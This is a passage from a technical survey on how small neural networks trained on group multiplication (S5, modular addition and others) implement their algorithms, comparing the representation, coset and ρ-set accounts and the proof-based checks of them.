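This is the Clock's score for the answer c, apart from a factor of 2. For 100 + 30 and the answer 17, the three rotations add up to a whole number of turns, so their product is the identity matrix, which has trace 2.

### The algorithm and why it peaks at the right answer

Chughtai and colleagues call their algorithm group composition via representations.

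1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply the matrices to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. The output weights hold ρ(c⁻¹) for every possible answer c, and the logit for c is the character of abc⁻¹, which is tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)).

When c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity, and its character equals the dimension d of the irrep. No other element has a larger character. In a group of n elements, the nth power of every element is the identity, so the nth power of its matrix is the identity matrix. Each of the matrix's d eigenvalues (the factors by which it scales certain directions) is therefore a complex number of absolute value 1. The character is the trace of the matrix, which is the sum of these eigenvalues, so it equals d only if they are all 1, which is true only of the identity matrix.

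A wrong answer can tie with the right one if the irrep gives both the same matrix. The sign irrep, for example, gives the same score to all 60 answers of the same parity. The standard irrep gives every element a different matrix, so it can solve the task alone.

The standard irrep's score for c is the number of objects that c and ab send to the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and the ten answers that differ from it by one swap score 2. Those ten are permutations of opposite sign to the right answer, so if the network adds the sign character with at least half the weight of the standard one, the right answer's lead grows from 2 to 3.

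### Evidence from a network trained on S5

Chughtai and colleagues studied one network in detail, which has no attention. Separate embeddings turn a and b into vectors, a layer of 128 ReLU neurons takes both vectors as input, and an unembedding matrix produces 120 logits. They trained it on 40% of the 14,400 pairs for 250,000 epochs, with the same optimizer, learning rate and weight decay as Nanda and colleagues.

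They first compared the logits with each irrep's characters across all 1,728,000 combinations of a, b and c. The cosine similarity was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the others. Together, the two characters explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

The weights contain the same two irreps. The standard irrep accounts for 93.0% of each embedding and the sign irrep for 6.95%. In the unembedding, the shares are 84.5% and 9.58%. In random matrices, they would be about 13% and 0.8%. Each matrix could have rank 120, but nearly all of its content lies in 17 directions, 16 for the standard irrep's entries and one for the sign irrep.

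Every active neuron specializes in one irrep. The table shows how much of the neurons' variance each kind of term explains.

| Neurons | ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(ab) | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 for the sign irrep | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| 119 for the standard irrep | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The other two neurons never fire. The mechanism for the sign irrep is easy to see. Writing s and t for the signs of a and b, a neuron that computes ReLU(s + t) outputs 2 when both signs are positive and 0 otherwise. This equals (1 + s + t + st)/2, which gives the three equal shares in the table. Four such neurons multiply the signs exactly:

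ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(-s - t) - ReLU(s - t) - ReLU(t - s) = 2st.

Chughtai and colleagues print this formula with four plus signs, which would give the constant 2. The minus signs match their own finding that the unembedding gives the last two kinds of neuron negative weights.

The mechanism for the standard irrep is less clear. The paper shows how ReLU neurons could multiply numbers that are always -1, 0 or 1, but that construction needs bias terms, which this network lacks. The paper also recovers the matrices ρ(ab) from the activations with a mean squared error below 10^-8. If the activations were first projected onto functions of ab, as the paper's description suggests, the match would be almost exact whenever all 16 entries were present. The recovery therefore shows that the neurons contain ρ(ab), but not that they compute it by multiplying matrices.

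The ablations resemble those of Nanda and colleagues. A uniform guess among 120 answers has a loss of 4.79.

| Edit | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10^-6 |
| Replace the neurons by the entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00 × 10^-7 |
| Keep only the 17 directions the unembedding reads | 12% lower |
| Keep only the rest of the unembedding | 4.80 |
| Remove ρ(ab) for the sign irrep from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Remove ρ(ab) for the standard irrep from the neurons | 7.55 |
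| Remove both characters from the logits | 7.60 |

Removing the terms in ρ(a) and ρ(b) from the neurons did not change the loss, although these terms make up most of the neurons' variance. Keeping only the two characters in the logits lowered the loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues also write that removing the other 15% of the logits leaves the loss unchanged. This seems to be the same edit, reported with a different result.

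The algorithm predicts that removing the standard irrep leaves 60 answers tied, while removing the sign irrep leaves the correct answer with the highest logit but brings ten wrong answers closer to it. Given the measured proportions and a loss of 7 × 10^-7 with both characters, the loss with the standard character alone should be about 10^-4. The measured loss after removing the sign character from the logits is 0.0006, and noise in the remaining logits could account for the difference.

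Restricted and excluded loss also apply to this network. Memorization lasted until about epoch 2,000, circuit formation until epoch 87,000, and cleanup until epoch 120,000. The network learned the sign irrep around epoch 250 and the standard irrep around epoch 50,000. In a run with a different random initialization, the test loss dropped twice, and the second drop came after the network learned a five-dimensional irrep.

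### Seven groups and many random starts

To find out whether other networks learn the same thing, Chughtai and colleagues trained 56 networks, with four random starts for each combination of seven groups and two architectures (attention-free networks and transformers). Besides S5, they used the cyclic groups C113 and C118, the groups D59 and D61 (the rotations and reflections of polygons with 59 and 61 sides), S6 (the rearrangements of six objects) and A5 (the 60 even rearrangements of five objects). In the table, "fit" is the share of the logits' variance that the characters of the learned irreps explain.

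| Group | Irreps learned, no attention | Irreps learned, transformer | Fit, no attention | Fit, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C113 | 10 to 15 | 3 to 4 | 93% to 98% | 95% to 98% |
| C118 | 11 to 12 | 3 to 5 | 97% to 98% | 97% to 99% |
| D59 | 9 to 12 | 3 to 5 | 49% to 57% | 46% to 68% |
| D61 | 11 to 15 | 3 to 9 | 50% to 55% | 41% to 59% |
| S5 | 2 to 4 | 2 | 39% to 85% | 59% to 73% |
| S6 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 2 | 35% to 64% | 45% to 66% |
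| A5 | 3 to 4 | 1 to 3 | 44% to 51% | 25% to 63% |

The embeddings support the algorithm in every group, since the learned irreps explain at least 94% of them on average. But the logits fit well only for the cyclic groups. Among the 40 networks trained on other groups, the median fit is about 53%, and the highest is 84.8%, for an S5 network like the one studied in detail.

Chughtai and colleagues do not regard this as evidence against the algorithm, arguing that ReLU neurons multiply only approximately and also produce terms in ρ(a) and ρ(b), some of which leak into the logits. The losses partly support this explanation. For two S5 transformers, keeping only the terms in ρ(ab) lowered the loss from about 9 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-11, so the other terms are harmful overall. However, a Pizza-like network would also pass this test, because the edit averages over all pairs with the same product.

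The logits for the cyclic groups fit well, but in 14 of the 16 networks the restricted loss is at least 300 times the test loss. In one C118 transformer, the restricted loss is 1.01 and the test loss is 1.6 × 10^-7. Averaging over pairs with the same product cannot raise the average loss, so the restriction must also have removed something useful, perhaps a weaker irrep missing from the list. Chughtai and colleagues' summary that restricting the networks does not affect performance is therefore too strong for these groups.

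The long lists for attention-free networks also exaggerate how many separate frequencies these networks use. An irrep counts as learned if its similarity to the logits exceeds 0.005, a threshold low enough to include weak side effects. In one C118 network, the last six frequencies listed (2, 20, 24, 28, 44 and 56) are the doubles of the first six (1, 49, 12, 45, 22 and 31), counting k and 118 − k as the same frequency. Clipping would explain this, because it adds weaker waves at twice a neuron's frequency.

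Chughtai and colleagues use these results to test universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. Under the strong version, networks trained in the same way should learn the same irreps, while under the weak version they should share only general principles, such as the algorithm.

They also trained 50 networks on S5 that differed only in their random initialization. Most learned two irreps, typically the sign and the standard one. The other four-dimensional irrep and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never did. Networks tended to learn low-dimensional irreps, as the researchers had expected, but did not always do so. They also learned the standard irrep more often than its product with the sign, although the product performs better with weights of the same size. According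 to the character table above, the product alone separates the correct answer from the closest wrong answers by 3, while the standard irrep alone separates them by only 2.

This is strong evidence against strong universality, since only the random initialization varied. The evidence for weak universality depends on whether all these networks use the algorithm, and the fits to the logits leave room for doubt outside the cyclic groups. Other researchers have proposed that the neurons respond to cosets instead. The two descriptions can overlap, because a function can be constant on cosets and still be a combination of one irrep's entries. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) gives a lemma for this case.

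### Networks with the largest margin use irreps

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains why networks learn irreps by deriving their use from a preference for large margins. A network's margin is the smallest amount, across all inputs, by which the right answer's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong answer. An earlier theorem shows that as the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the network that minimizes the penalized loss approaches the largest margin possible for the size of its weights.

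"Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization" studies networks with one layer of squaring neurons, trained on the whole table. It shows that, for modular addition, a neuron's contribution to the right answer's average lead over the wrong answers is a sum over frequencies. Each term is the product of three Fourier coefficients, one each from the weights for a, the weights for b and the output weights. For a given total of squared weights, the lead is largest when the neuron uses only one frequency. If it splits its squared weights equally between two frequencies, every coefficient shrinks by a factor of 0.71 and every product by a factor of 0.35, so the two products together give only 71% of the lead that one frequency would.

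This explains why each neuron uses one frequency. The same calculation shows that the output phase must equal the sum of the input phases. The theorem also requires the network as a whole to use every frequency, because all wrong answers tie when the margin is largest, and a pattern with one peak and equal values elsewhere contains every frequency.

For other groups, irreducible representations (irreps) replace frequencies. The theorem covers groups whose irreps are all real and satisfy a condition on their characters, which holds for the permutation groups of up to five objects. It also requires a minimum width, which is 1,190 neurons for S5, the group of permutations of five objects. Under these conditions, each neuron uses one irrep, and the network uses every irrep except the trivial one. If the condition on characters fails, each neuron still uses one irrep, but the network may leave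 some out.

Morwani and colleagues also show that a network can answer correctly without sparse waves. Two squaring neurons can store one entry of the table, because (x + y)² - (x - y)² = 4xy is nonzero only when x and y, the indicators for a and b, are both on. A network with two such neurons for each pair (a, b) answers everything correctly and spreads its weights evenly over all frequencies, but its margin is smaller. For addition modulo 113, it would need 25,538 neurons, so a network with 512 could not store the table this way.

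Their experiments show how far the theorem extends to ReLU. In networks trained on addition modulo 71, the strongest frequency accounted for almost all of the embedding's strength for each squaring neuron and about 90% for each ReLU neuron. The ReLU network used an ordinary weight penalty, while the squaring network used the penalty that the theorem assumes, so the comparison changes both the activation function and the penalty.

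### How training selects an irrep

A theorem about the best network does not show that training will find it. He, Wang and colleagues addressed this in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (June 2026), which extends their analysis of modular addition to every finite group.

In their set-up, training at first changes only the directions of each neuron's weights, while their lengths stay fixed and the logits stay close to zero. They prove that, with probability one over the random start, each neuron converges to a single non-trivial irrep (and its complex conjugate, if different). Training increases an "energy" built from the same kind of triple product that Morwani and colleagues found. The proof shows that the other resting points are either unstable or reachable only from a set of starting points with probability zero.

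According to the theorem, each neuron also ends up depending on its irrep's matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) only through one number from each, although its weights could use all d² entries. For a real irrep, these numbers are q·ρ(a)p and p·ρ(b)r, where p, q and r are directions, and the output weight for c is proportional to q·ρ(c)r. Both inputs share the direction p, which is the counterpart of phase alignment.

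This shared direction lets many simple neurons jointly multiply matrices. Squaring the sum of the two numbers produces the product (q·ρ(a)p)(p·ρ(b)r), along with unwanted squares. Adding these products over neurons whose directions p form an orthonormal basis gives q·ρ(a)ρ(b)r, because a matrix product is a sum over a shared index. If q and r are also spread evenly, the logits become the characters of abc⁻¹ and the unwanted squares cancel. Step 2 of the algorithm could therefore arise without any single neuron multiplying matrices.

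He and colleagues prove that the directions spread out in this way, and that perfect accuracy follows, only for commutative groups in which no irrep except the trivial one is its own conjugate. C113 meets these conditions, but C118 and S5 do not. For noncommutative groups, their evidence is experimental and includes a network that reached perfect accuracy on a group of 21 elements. Their convergence result applies to training on an approximate loss as time goes to infinity. They show that training on the true loss stays close to training on the approximate loss only for a limited time.

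| Assumption | Morwani and colleagues | He and colleagues | Chughtai and colleagues' S5 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Squaring | Squaring | ReLU |
| Width for S5 | At least 1,190 | Any for the result about single neurons | 128 |
| Training data | Whole table | Whole table | 40% of the table |
| Control of weight size | Vanishing penalty | Fixed length, then free growth | Weight decay of 1 |
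| Irreps used for S5 | All six non-trivial ones | Not settled | Two |

Both theorems match the most consistent finding in the experiments, that each neuron specializes in one irreducible representation. Neither explains grokking, because both concern training on the whole group table, which leaves no unseen pairs.

The theorems do not explain why the trained networks use so few irreps. ReLU does not seem to be the cause, because the ReLU networks of Morwani and colleagues spread their neurons almost evenly over all frequencies. Those networks feed the inputs directly into the neurons, while the networks of Chughtai and colleagues first pass them through a trained embedding. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this extra matrix favours low-rank weights and therefore few irreps. This fits McCracken and colleagues' finding that adding a trained embedding makes networks switch to a few frequencies.

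The experiments also differ in which irreps the networks learn. He and colleagues found that more neurons learn irreps of higher dimension, because random starting weights contain more of these irreps. The irrep with the highest dimension never appeared in the 50 networks trained on S5. Weight decay, the trained embedding and the smaller width are possible reasons for the difference. Training He and colleagues' network on S5 with one of these changes at a time would show which of them matters.

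## The coset account and its dispute with the representation account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, retrained the attention-free network of Chughtai and colleagues and found a different algorithm in it. They found no evidence that its neurons multiply matrices, except for the single number that gives a permutation's sign. In their account, each neuron tests whether the product ab belongs to a certain set of permutations, called a coset, and the output layer combines the results of many such tests. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, again on 40% of the pairs.

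### Subgroups and cosets

The five objects that S5 permutes are numbered by their starting places. In S5, 24 permutations leave object 5 in place 5. Doing two of these in a row, or undoing one, also leaves object 5 in place, so the 24 permutations form a subgroup (a group within S5), called H_5. Likewise, H_1 is the subgroup of 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place 1.

Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element g gives a coset, which is left or right depending on which side g is on. The left coset gH_5 contains the permutations made by applying an element of H_5 first and then g. Object 5 stays in place 5 until g is applied, so gH_5 consists of all the permutations that put object 5 in one particular place. There are five left cosets, one for each place, and together they cover all 120 permutations. The right coset H_1g contains the permutations made by applying g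 first and then an element of H_1. The element of H_1 leaves the object in place 1 where it is, so H_1g consists of all the permutations that bring one particular object into place 1.

Let t be the swap of places 1 and 5. Doing t, then any element of H_5, then t again leaves object 1 in place 1, so tH_5t = H_1. Subgroups related in this way are called conjugate, and they share a coset. Here the shared coset is H_1t = tH_5, the 24 permutations that put object 5 in place 1.

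The 60 even permutations form the subgroup A5, whose only other coset contains the odd permutations. The parities of a and b determine the parity of ab. The cosets of H_5 lack this property, because where a and b each put object 5 doesn't determine where ab puts it. If b moves object 5 to place 4, its final place depends on where a moves the object in place 4.

### The sign neuron

Let s and t now stand for the signs of a and b, +1 for even and -1 for odd. A typical sign neuron adds s from its left input and -t from its right input, then clips the sum.

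| a | b | Sum s - t | Output | Product ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | -2 | 0 | Odd |

If the neuron outputs 2, the product must be odd. An output of 0 is ambiguous because it occurs in three equally common cases, and the product is even in two of them. A second neuron with both signs reversed outputs 2 in the remaining odd case, and every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two sign neurons. Their text swaps the last two cases, but their formula and diagram agree with the table.

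### A neuron for H_1 and H_5

Other neurons use a pair of conjugate subgroups. In the example for H_1 and H_5, the left value is 4, 2, 0, -2 or -4 when a moves the object in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively, to place 1. The right value is -4, -2, 0, 2 or 4 when b puts object 5 in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The table shows the sums before clipping.

| a fills place 1 from | b puts 5 in place 1 | In place 2 | In place 3 | In place 4 | In place 5 |
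|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Place 2 | -2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Place 3 | -4 | -2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Place 4 | -6 | -4 | -2 | 0 | 2 |
| Place 5 | -8 | -6 | -4 | -2 | 0 |

The product puts object 5 in place 1 exactly when b moves object 5 to some place and a moves the object in that place to place 1. These are the five cases on the diagonal, where the two values cancel. After clipping, a positive output means that object 5 is not in place 1. If the output is zero, there is a one-in-three chance that object 5 is there, because 5 of the 15 combinations that give zero are on the diagonal. Adding the output of a mirror neuron, with both signs reversed, gives a sum that is zero only on the diagonal.

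There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of place and object. The answers fill a 5 × 5 grid with one "yes" in every row and column, which is the permutation matrix of ab. Each permutation has a different set of five "yes" answers. If ab only swaps the first two objects, for example, the answer is "yes" for object 2 in place 1, object 1 in place 2, and objects 3, 4 and 5 in their own places.

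When the neuron for object 5 in place 1 fires, the output weights lower the logits of the 24 answers that put the object there. The right answer's logit is never lowered, because all five of its placements are correct. Stander and colleagues report that the unembedding uses the neurons almost exactly in this way. Every network had some neurons for the subgroups H_i, and many also had neurons for other subgroups, in some cases only one or two.

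### Measuring concentration on cosets

Stander and colleagues began with histograms of the neurons' values before clipping. One neuron's left values were nearly constant on each coset of F20, a subgroup of 20 permutations that act on the numbers 0 to 4 as x → mx + n modulo 5, with m not zero. Almost every other neuron also took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to the cosets of some subgroup.

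To measure this pattern, they treat a neuron's left or right value as a function f on the group and compute

C_H(f) = Σ Var[f on gH] / Var[f], with the sum running over the cosets of H.

C_H is zero if f is constant on every coset. It can exceed 1 because the formula as printed adds the variances within cosets instead of averaging them. For the F20 neuron's left value, C_H was 2.96 after 100,000 training steps, when the variance within the six cosets averaged 49% of the total, and below 10^-5 after 130,000. Stander and colleagues treat 1 as the level at which cosets no longer help to describe the neuron, but with six cosets, a C_H of 1 means that the cosets already explain five-sixths of the variance.

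S5 has only 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, so every subgroup could be tested on every neuron. Over 99.2% of neurons had a C_H below 1 for some subgroup, and most of these values were below 10^-6. The search doesn't always identify a single subgroup, because a function that is constant on the cosets of H is also constant on the cosets of every smaller subgroup inside H.

They then removed the neurons whose lowest C_H was 1 or more. Accuracy was unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. When they lowered the threshold to 10^-7, the median network lost 42 of its 128 neurons and still answered everything correctly, but accuracy collapsed in many other networks. These ablations show that the networks rely on neurons with clean coset patterns, but the same neurons also specialize in a single irrep.

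### Interventions that do not separate the accounts

Stander and colleagues argued that observation alone can't establish a mechanism, and tested their proposed mechanism by editing the 128 S5 networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues, repeats the edits on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group's only subgroups are the whole group and the identity, so these networks can't be using cosets. In the table, N(m, s) is random noise with mean m and spread s.

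| Edit | Accuracy, S5 | Loss, S5 | Accuracy, mod 53 | Loss, mod 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10^-6 | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Exchange left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 1.97 × 10^-6 | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the left input only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the right input only | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU by the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10^-13 | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
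| Add noise N(0, 0.1) | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10^-6 | 99.51% | 0.0752 |
| Add noise N(0, 1) | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| Add noise N(1, 1) | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise N(-1, 1) | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

Wu and colleagues trained their networks for less time, which explains the higher starting loss. Every edit affects both kinds of network in the same direction, so none of the results is specific to cosets.

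The representation account of Chughtai and colleagues also predicts the results of the sign reversals. Reversing both inputs leaves the matrix product unchanged, because (-ρ(a))(-ρ(b)) = ρ(ab). Reversing one input gives -ρ(ab), so the right answer gets the lowest logit instead of the highest, and accuracy falls to zero, below the 0.8% expected from guessing. The coset account predicts the same result, because the values no longer cancel for the right answer.

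Swapping the left and right embeddings would damage almost any network of this design, because the weights that read the left embedding were never trained to read the right one. The swap destroys even networks trained on modular addition, where the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowers the loss, which Stander and colleagues find strange and say the representation account doesn't predict. Chughtai and colleagues don't specify how ReLU neurons multiply matrices, so their account makes no prediction here. But the improvement follows from ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. If the linear halves cancel across neurons, as they do in modular addition, replacing ReLU with |z| doubles every logit. This doubles the right answer's lead, which roughly squares a small loss. The square of the original loss, 1.97 × 10^-6, is 3.9 × 10^-12, about ten times the loss measured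 with the absolute value. Stander and colleagues describe the loss as about halved, but their table shows it falling by a factor of five million.

In the noise experiments, pushing neurons' inputs up did more harm than pushing them down. The coset account attributes this to the many inputs that should be exactly zero. However, any ReLU network is likely to perform worse if noise switches on neurons that should be off. The representation account makes no definite prediction about noise.

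All these edits affect every neuron at once. A more specific test would remove only the neurons for one coset. Without the neurons for object 5 in place 1, the 24 answers with that placement would no longer receive one of their penalties, and most of the network's new mistakes should be among those answers.

### Why the same evidence fits both accounts

The same neuron can have both the distinct values that Stander and colleagues found and the irreps that Chughtai and colleagues found. In the H_1 example, the first row of the 5 × 5 permutation matrix of a has a single 1, in the column of the place from which a fills place 1. Multiplying this row by the list (4, 2, 0, -2, -4) gives the neuron's left value. The list sums to zero, so only the standard irrep, the four-dimensional part of the permutation matrix, contributes. A group Fourier transform of this neuron therefore gives a pure standard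 irrep, even though a histogram of its left values shows five distinct values.

Stander and colleagues prove in general that if a function is constant on the cosets of H, its Fourier transform is zero except at the irreps contained in the representation that permutes those cosets. For H_i these are only the trivial and standard irreps. For F20 they are the trivial irrep and one of dimension five, and for A5 the trivial and sign irreps. The coset account therefore also predicts sparse spectra.

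The logits don't distinguish the two accounts either. Up to a constant, the standard character of abc⁻¹ is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, so a network that scores answers by counting shared cosets has logits that correlate with the character even though it doesn't compute a trace.

A coset network could pass the ablation tests of Chughtai and colleagues for the same reason. Suppose every neuron uses the list from the example, and count only the 25 neurons without their mirrors. The right answer then scores 8. The ten answers that differ from it by one swap score between 0 and 6, depending on which places the swap involves, whereas the character gives all ten the same score. Keeping only the terms that depend on ab averages the scores over all 120 pairs with the same product. Each of the ten answers then scores 4, half the right answer's score, as with the character.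 The edit would therefore turn a coset network into an ideal character network and raise the right answer's smallest lead from 2 to 4. This fits the lower loss that Chughtai and colleagues measured after such edits.

Stander and colleagues found that neurons take few values, which the representation account does not explain. They also found that the output weights of neurons with the same coset had an average correlation of 0.814, compared with -0.002 for neurons that shared only a family of conjugate subgroups, although such neurons often use the same irrep. They add that S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps, so the two descriptions can't match one to one. Neurons for a subgroup of ten elements used different five-dimensional irreps in different runs.

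This last observation is also hard for the coset account to explain. The indicator function of the twelve-element subgroup A4, for example, has 44.4% of its strength in the standard irrep, 44.4% in the standard irrep times the sign, and 11.2% in the sign irrep. Yet trained neurons take values on the cosets that make all irreps but one cancel. Stander and colleagues say they have no explanation for this, but suspect it comes from the preference for large margins that Morwani and colleagues studied.

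### Vectors that the matrices only rearrange

Wu and colleagues combine the two descriptions. For an irrep ρ, they define a ρ-set as a finite set of vectors that every matrix ρ(g) permutes. The standard irrep of S5 has a ρ-set of five vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions, and each permutation of the five objects permutes the vectors in the same way. The vectors the team recovered from the weights formed a tetrahedron in networks trained on S4 and an icosahedron in networks trained on A5.

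They found these sets by narrowing down what each neuron could be doing.

1. They wrote each neuron's left, right and output weights as weighted sums of one irrep's matrix entries, which gives three coefficient matrices per neuron.
2. The output matrix was close to a multiple of the product of the two input matrices. They had guessed this from modular addition, where the output phase is the sum of the input phases.
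3. Each coefficient matrix had approximately rank one, so a neuron reads a single number from ρ(a) and a single number from ρ(b).
4. Grouping the remaining vectors with a clustering algorithm gave a few tight clusters, and the matrices ρ(g) moved the cluster centres onto one another.

Let B be the ρ-set, u and v any two of its vectors, and p one fixed direction. The neurons for one ρ-set contribute

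logit for c = -Σ [u·ρ(c)v] ReLU[u·ρ(a)p - p·ρ(b)v], summed over all pairs u, v in B.

Each pair (u, v) has one neuron, or several whose strengths add up to the same total for every pair. The neuron clips the difference between one number from a and one number from b. Its output weight for c is minus the overlap between u and the rotated vector ρ(c)v. In the standard irrep of S5, if p is (4, 2, 0, -2, -4), u is the first of the five vectors and v is the fifth, this is the neuron for H_1 and H_5 from the example above. Its output weight is -4/5 for the 24 answers that put object 5 in place 1 and +1/5 for the other 96.

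The formula simplifies because ρ(a) and ρ(b) only rearrange B. Summing over the rearranged vectors instead of the original ones gives the same total:

logit for c = -Σ [u·ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v] ReLU[p·(u - v)].

The clipped factor no longer involves the inputs, and the logit depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹. When c is the right answer, a⁻¹cb⁻¹ is the identity, and the overlap u·v is largest for pairs with u = v. The clipped factor is zero for those pairs, so the largest overlaps do not lower the right answer's logit.

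Simple arithmetic completes the argument for the standard irrep of S5. Each answer assigns five objects to places, and each assignment lowers the answer's score by the clipped difference between two entries of p. A wrong answer pairs the five entries with the same entries in a different order, so the differences sum to zero before clipping. If the entries are all distinct, at least one difference is positive, so every wrong answer's score is lowered and the right answer's is unchanged. The 25 neurons are enough for this, without the mirror neurons.

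Wu and colleagues use the term bi-equivariance for this dependence on a⁻¹cb⁻¹ alone. Multiplying a on the left by some g, or b on the right by some h, only moves the logits to the correspondingly multiplied answers, so the logits for any pair are a rearrangement of those for the pair (identity, identity). In modular addition, bi-equivariance means that the logits depend only on a + b - c. This holds for the Clock but not for the Pizza, whose waves change height with a - b. The architecture doesn't enforce bi-equivariance, but the trained networks satisfy it approximately.

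### What was missing from the earlier accounts

Wu and colleagues mainly criticize the representation account for treating the ReLU step as a black box. It describes a neuron as using a combination of the entries of ρ(a) without specifying which combination or how the neurons work together. In their formula, the input weights for one irrep carry only ρ(a)p, which in the standard irrep is four numbers instead of the matrix's sixteen. The network would then have no full lookup table of input matrices, which agrees with Stander and colleagues' failure to find one. Counting the independent directions in the input weights would test this directly.

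The ρ-set account also explains why networks learned the standard irrep more often than its product with the sign representation, although both have dimension four. A full circuit needs one neuron for every pair of vectors in the set.

| Irrep of S5 | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons for a full circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | 25 |
| One of dimension five | 6 | 36 |
| Standard × sign | 10 | 100 |
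| The other of dimension five | 10 | 100 |
| Dimension six | 20 | 400 |

According to Wu and colleagues, the order matches how often Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned each irrep. Wu and colleagues print 12 for the second five-dimensional irrep, but the number should be 10, because the subgroup they list beside it has 12 elements, which gives a set of 120/12 = 10 vectors. Chughtai and colleagues, however, describe the middle three irreps as about equally common. Their networks had 128 neurons, enough for a full circuit for any irrep in the table except the six-dimensional one, which none of the networks learned.

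Wu and colleagues also have three objections to the coset account. Many choices of left and right values cancel whenever the product is in the coset, and some would work badly, for example because they also nearly cancel when it isn't. The account specifies the output weights just as loosely, requiring only that they be lower for answers in the coset. It also omits the bias, a constant that the networks add to each logit. The sign circuit needs the bias because its two neurons together output |s - t| = 1 - st. The output weights multiply this by minus the sign of c, and the bias cancels the part that doesn't depend on the inputs.

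Both earlier descriptions are true of the neurons, but each is incomplete. The character of the standard irrep is a combination of that irrep's entries, but it isn't constant on cosets because it peaks only at the identity. A function that is 1 on H_5 and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets, but it mixes the standard and trivial irreps. Wu and colleagues prove that a function with both properties must have the form u·ρ(g)p, with one of the vectors taken from a ρ-set. For a single input weight, their finding is therefore equivalent to the two earlier ones combined. They add findings about how the weights relate to each other: the link between a neuron's input and output, the shared direction p, and the complete set of pairs.

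### Where the ρ-set account stops

Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. Of 100 networks trained on S5, 55 fitted the account, and replacing all their weights with exact values from the formula lowered the loss in every case. In the other 45, either p differed between neurons or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Such defects appeared in 48% of the networks for S4 and 78% for A5. The networks in which p varied had higher losses and larger weights, so training may have stopped at a poorer solution. All 100 networks satisfied the two earlier descriptions, so checking those descriptions could not have separated the 55 from the 45. Wu and colleagues noticed the difference when they tried to use their account to prove bounds on accuracy.

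The S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied in detail probably doesn't fit the simplest version either. In a single circuit built on the five-vector set, the standard character can explain at most about 57% of the variation in the logits, whatever the direction p. In their network, it explains at least 79% of the variation that remains after excluding the sign character's share. Several circuits with different directions p would match the network more closely, because averaging over directions evens out the scores.

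The theorem of He and colleagues supports Wu and colleagues' description of individual neurons, because its squaring neurons have the same form as their ReLU neurons, with one direction p shared by both inputs. The two accounts differ in how the neurons combine, since p varies from neuron to neuron in the theorem but is the same for all the neurons of an irrep in Wu and colleagues' account. Wu and colleagues suggest that a constant p gives every input pair the same margin, as the solution with the largest margin requires, but they don't prove that training finds it. The theorem of He and colleagues also doesn't explain why u and v should settle on a finite set of vectors.

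For modular addition, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* similarly reconciles the Clock and the Pizza. It is less certain whether ρ-sets extend to groups whose irreps need complex numbers, as those of modular addition do. In preliminary results for such groups, Wu and colleagues found coefficient matrices of rank two instead of one. They speculate that the network runs the same circuit in complex numbers and keeps the real part.

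## Proofs of accuracy as a test of an explanation

Wu and colleagues found the gaps in their ρ-set account through proofs that follow a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method turns an explanation into a program called a verifier, which takes a network's weights and an explanation of them and returns a lower bound on the share of inputs that the network answers correctly.

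The bound has to hold even if the explanation is wrong. Otherwise a researcher could write "this network is always right" in the explanation and get a bound of 100%. The researcher therefore proves in advance that the verifier never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever weights and explanation it receives. This general proof and a record of the verifier's run on one network together prove the bound for that network. The record is much longer than the general proof, so the verifier's running time is a good measure of the combined proof's length.

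Two verifiers use no explanation of the network. One always returns zero, which is a valid lower bound on any network's accuracy but an uninformative one. The other, brute force, runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. A good explanation should allow a verifier to prove a bound well above zero in less time than brute force takes.

The network's accuracy on modular addition is easy to find by checking every input, so the proof is useful as a test of the explanation, not as a way to learn the accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on how to judge explanations of networks, describes the method as measuring an explanation's accuracy by how tight the bound is and its simplicity by how long the proof is.

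### A first test on a simpler task

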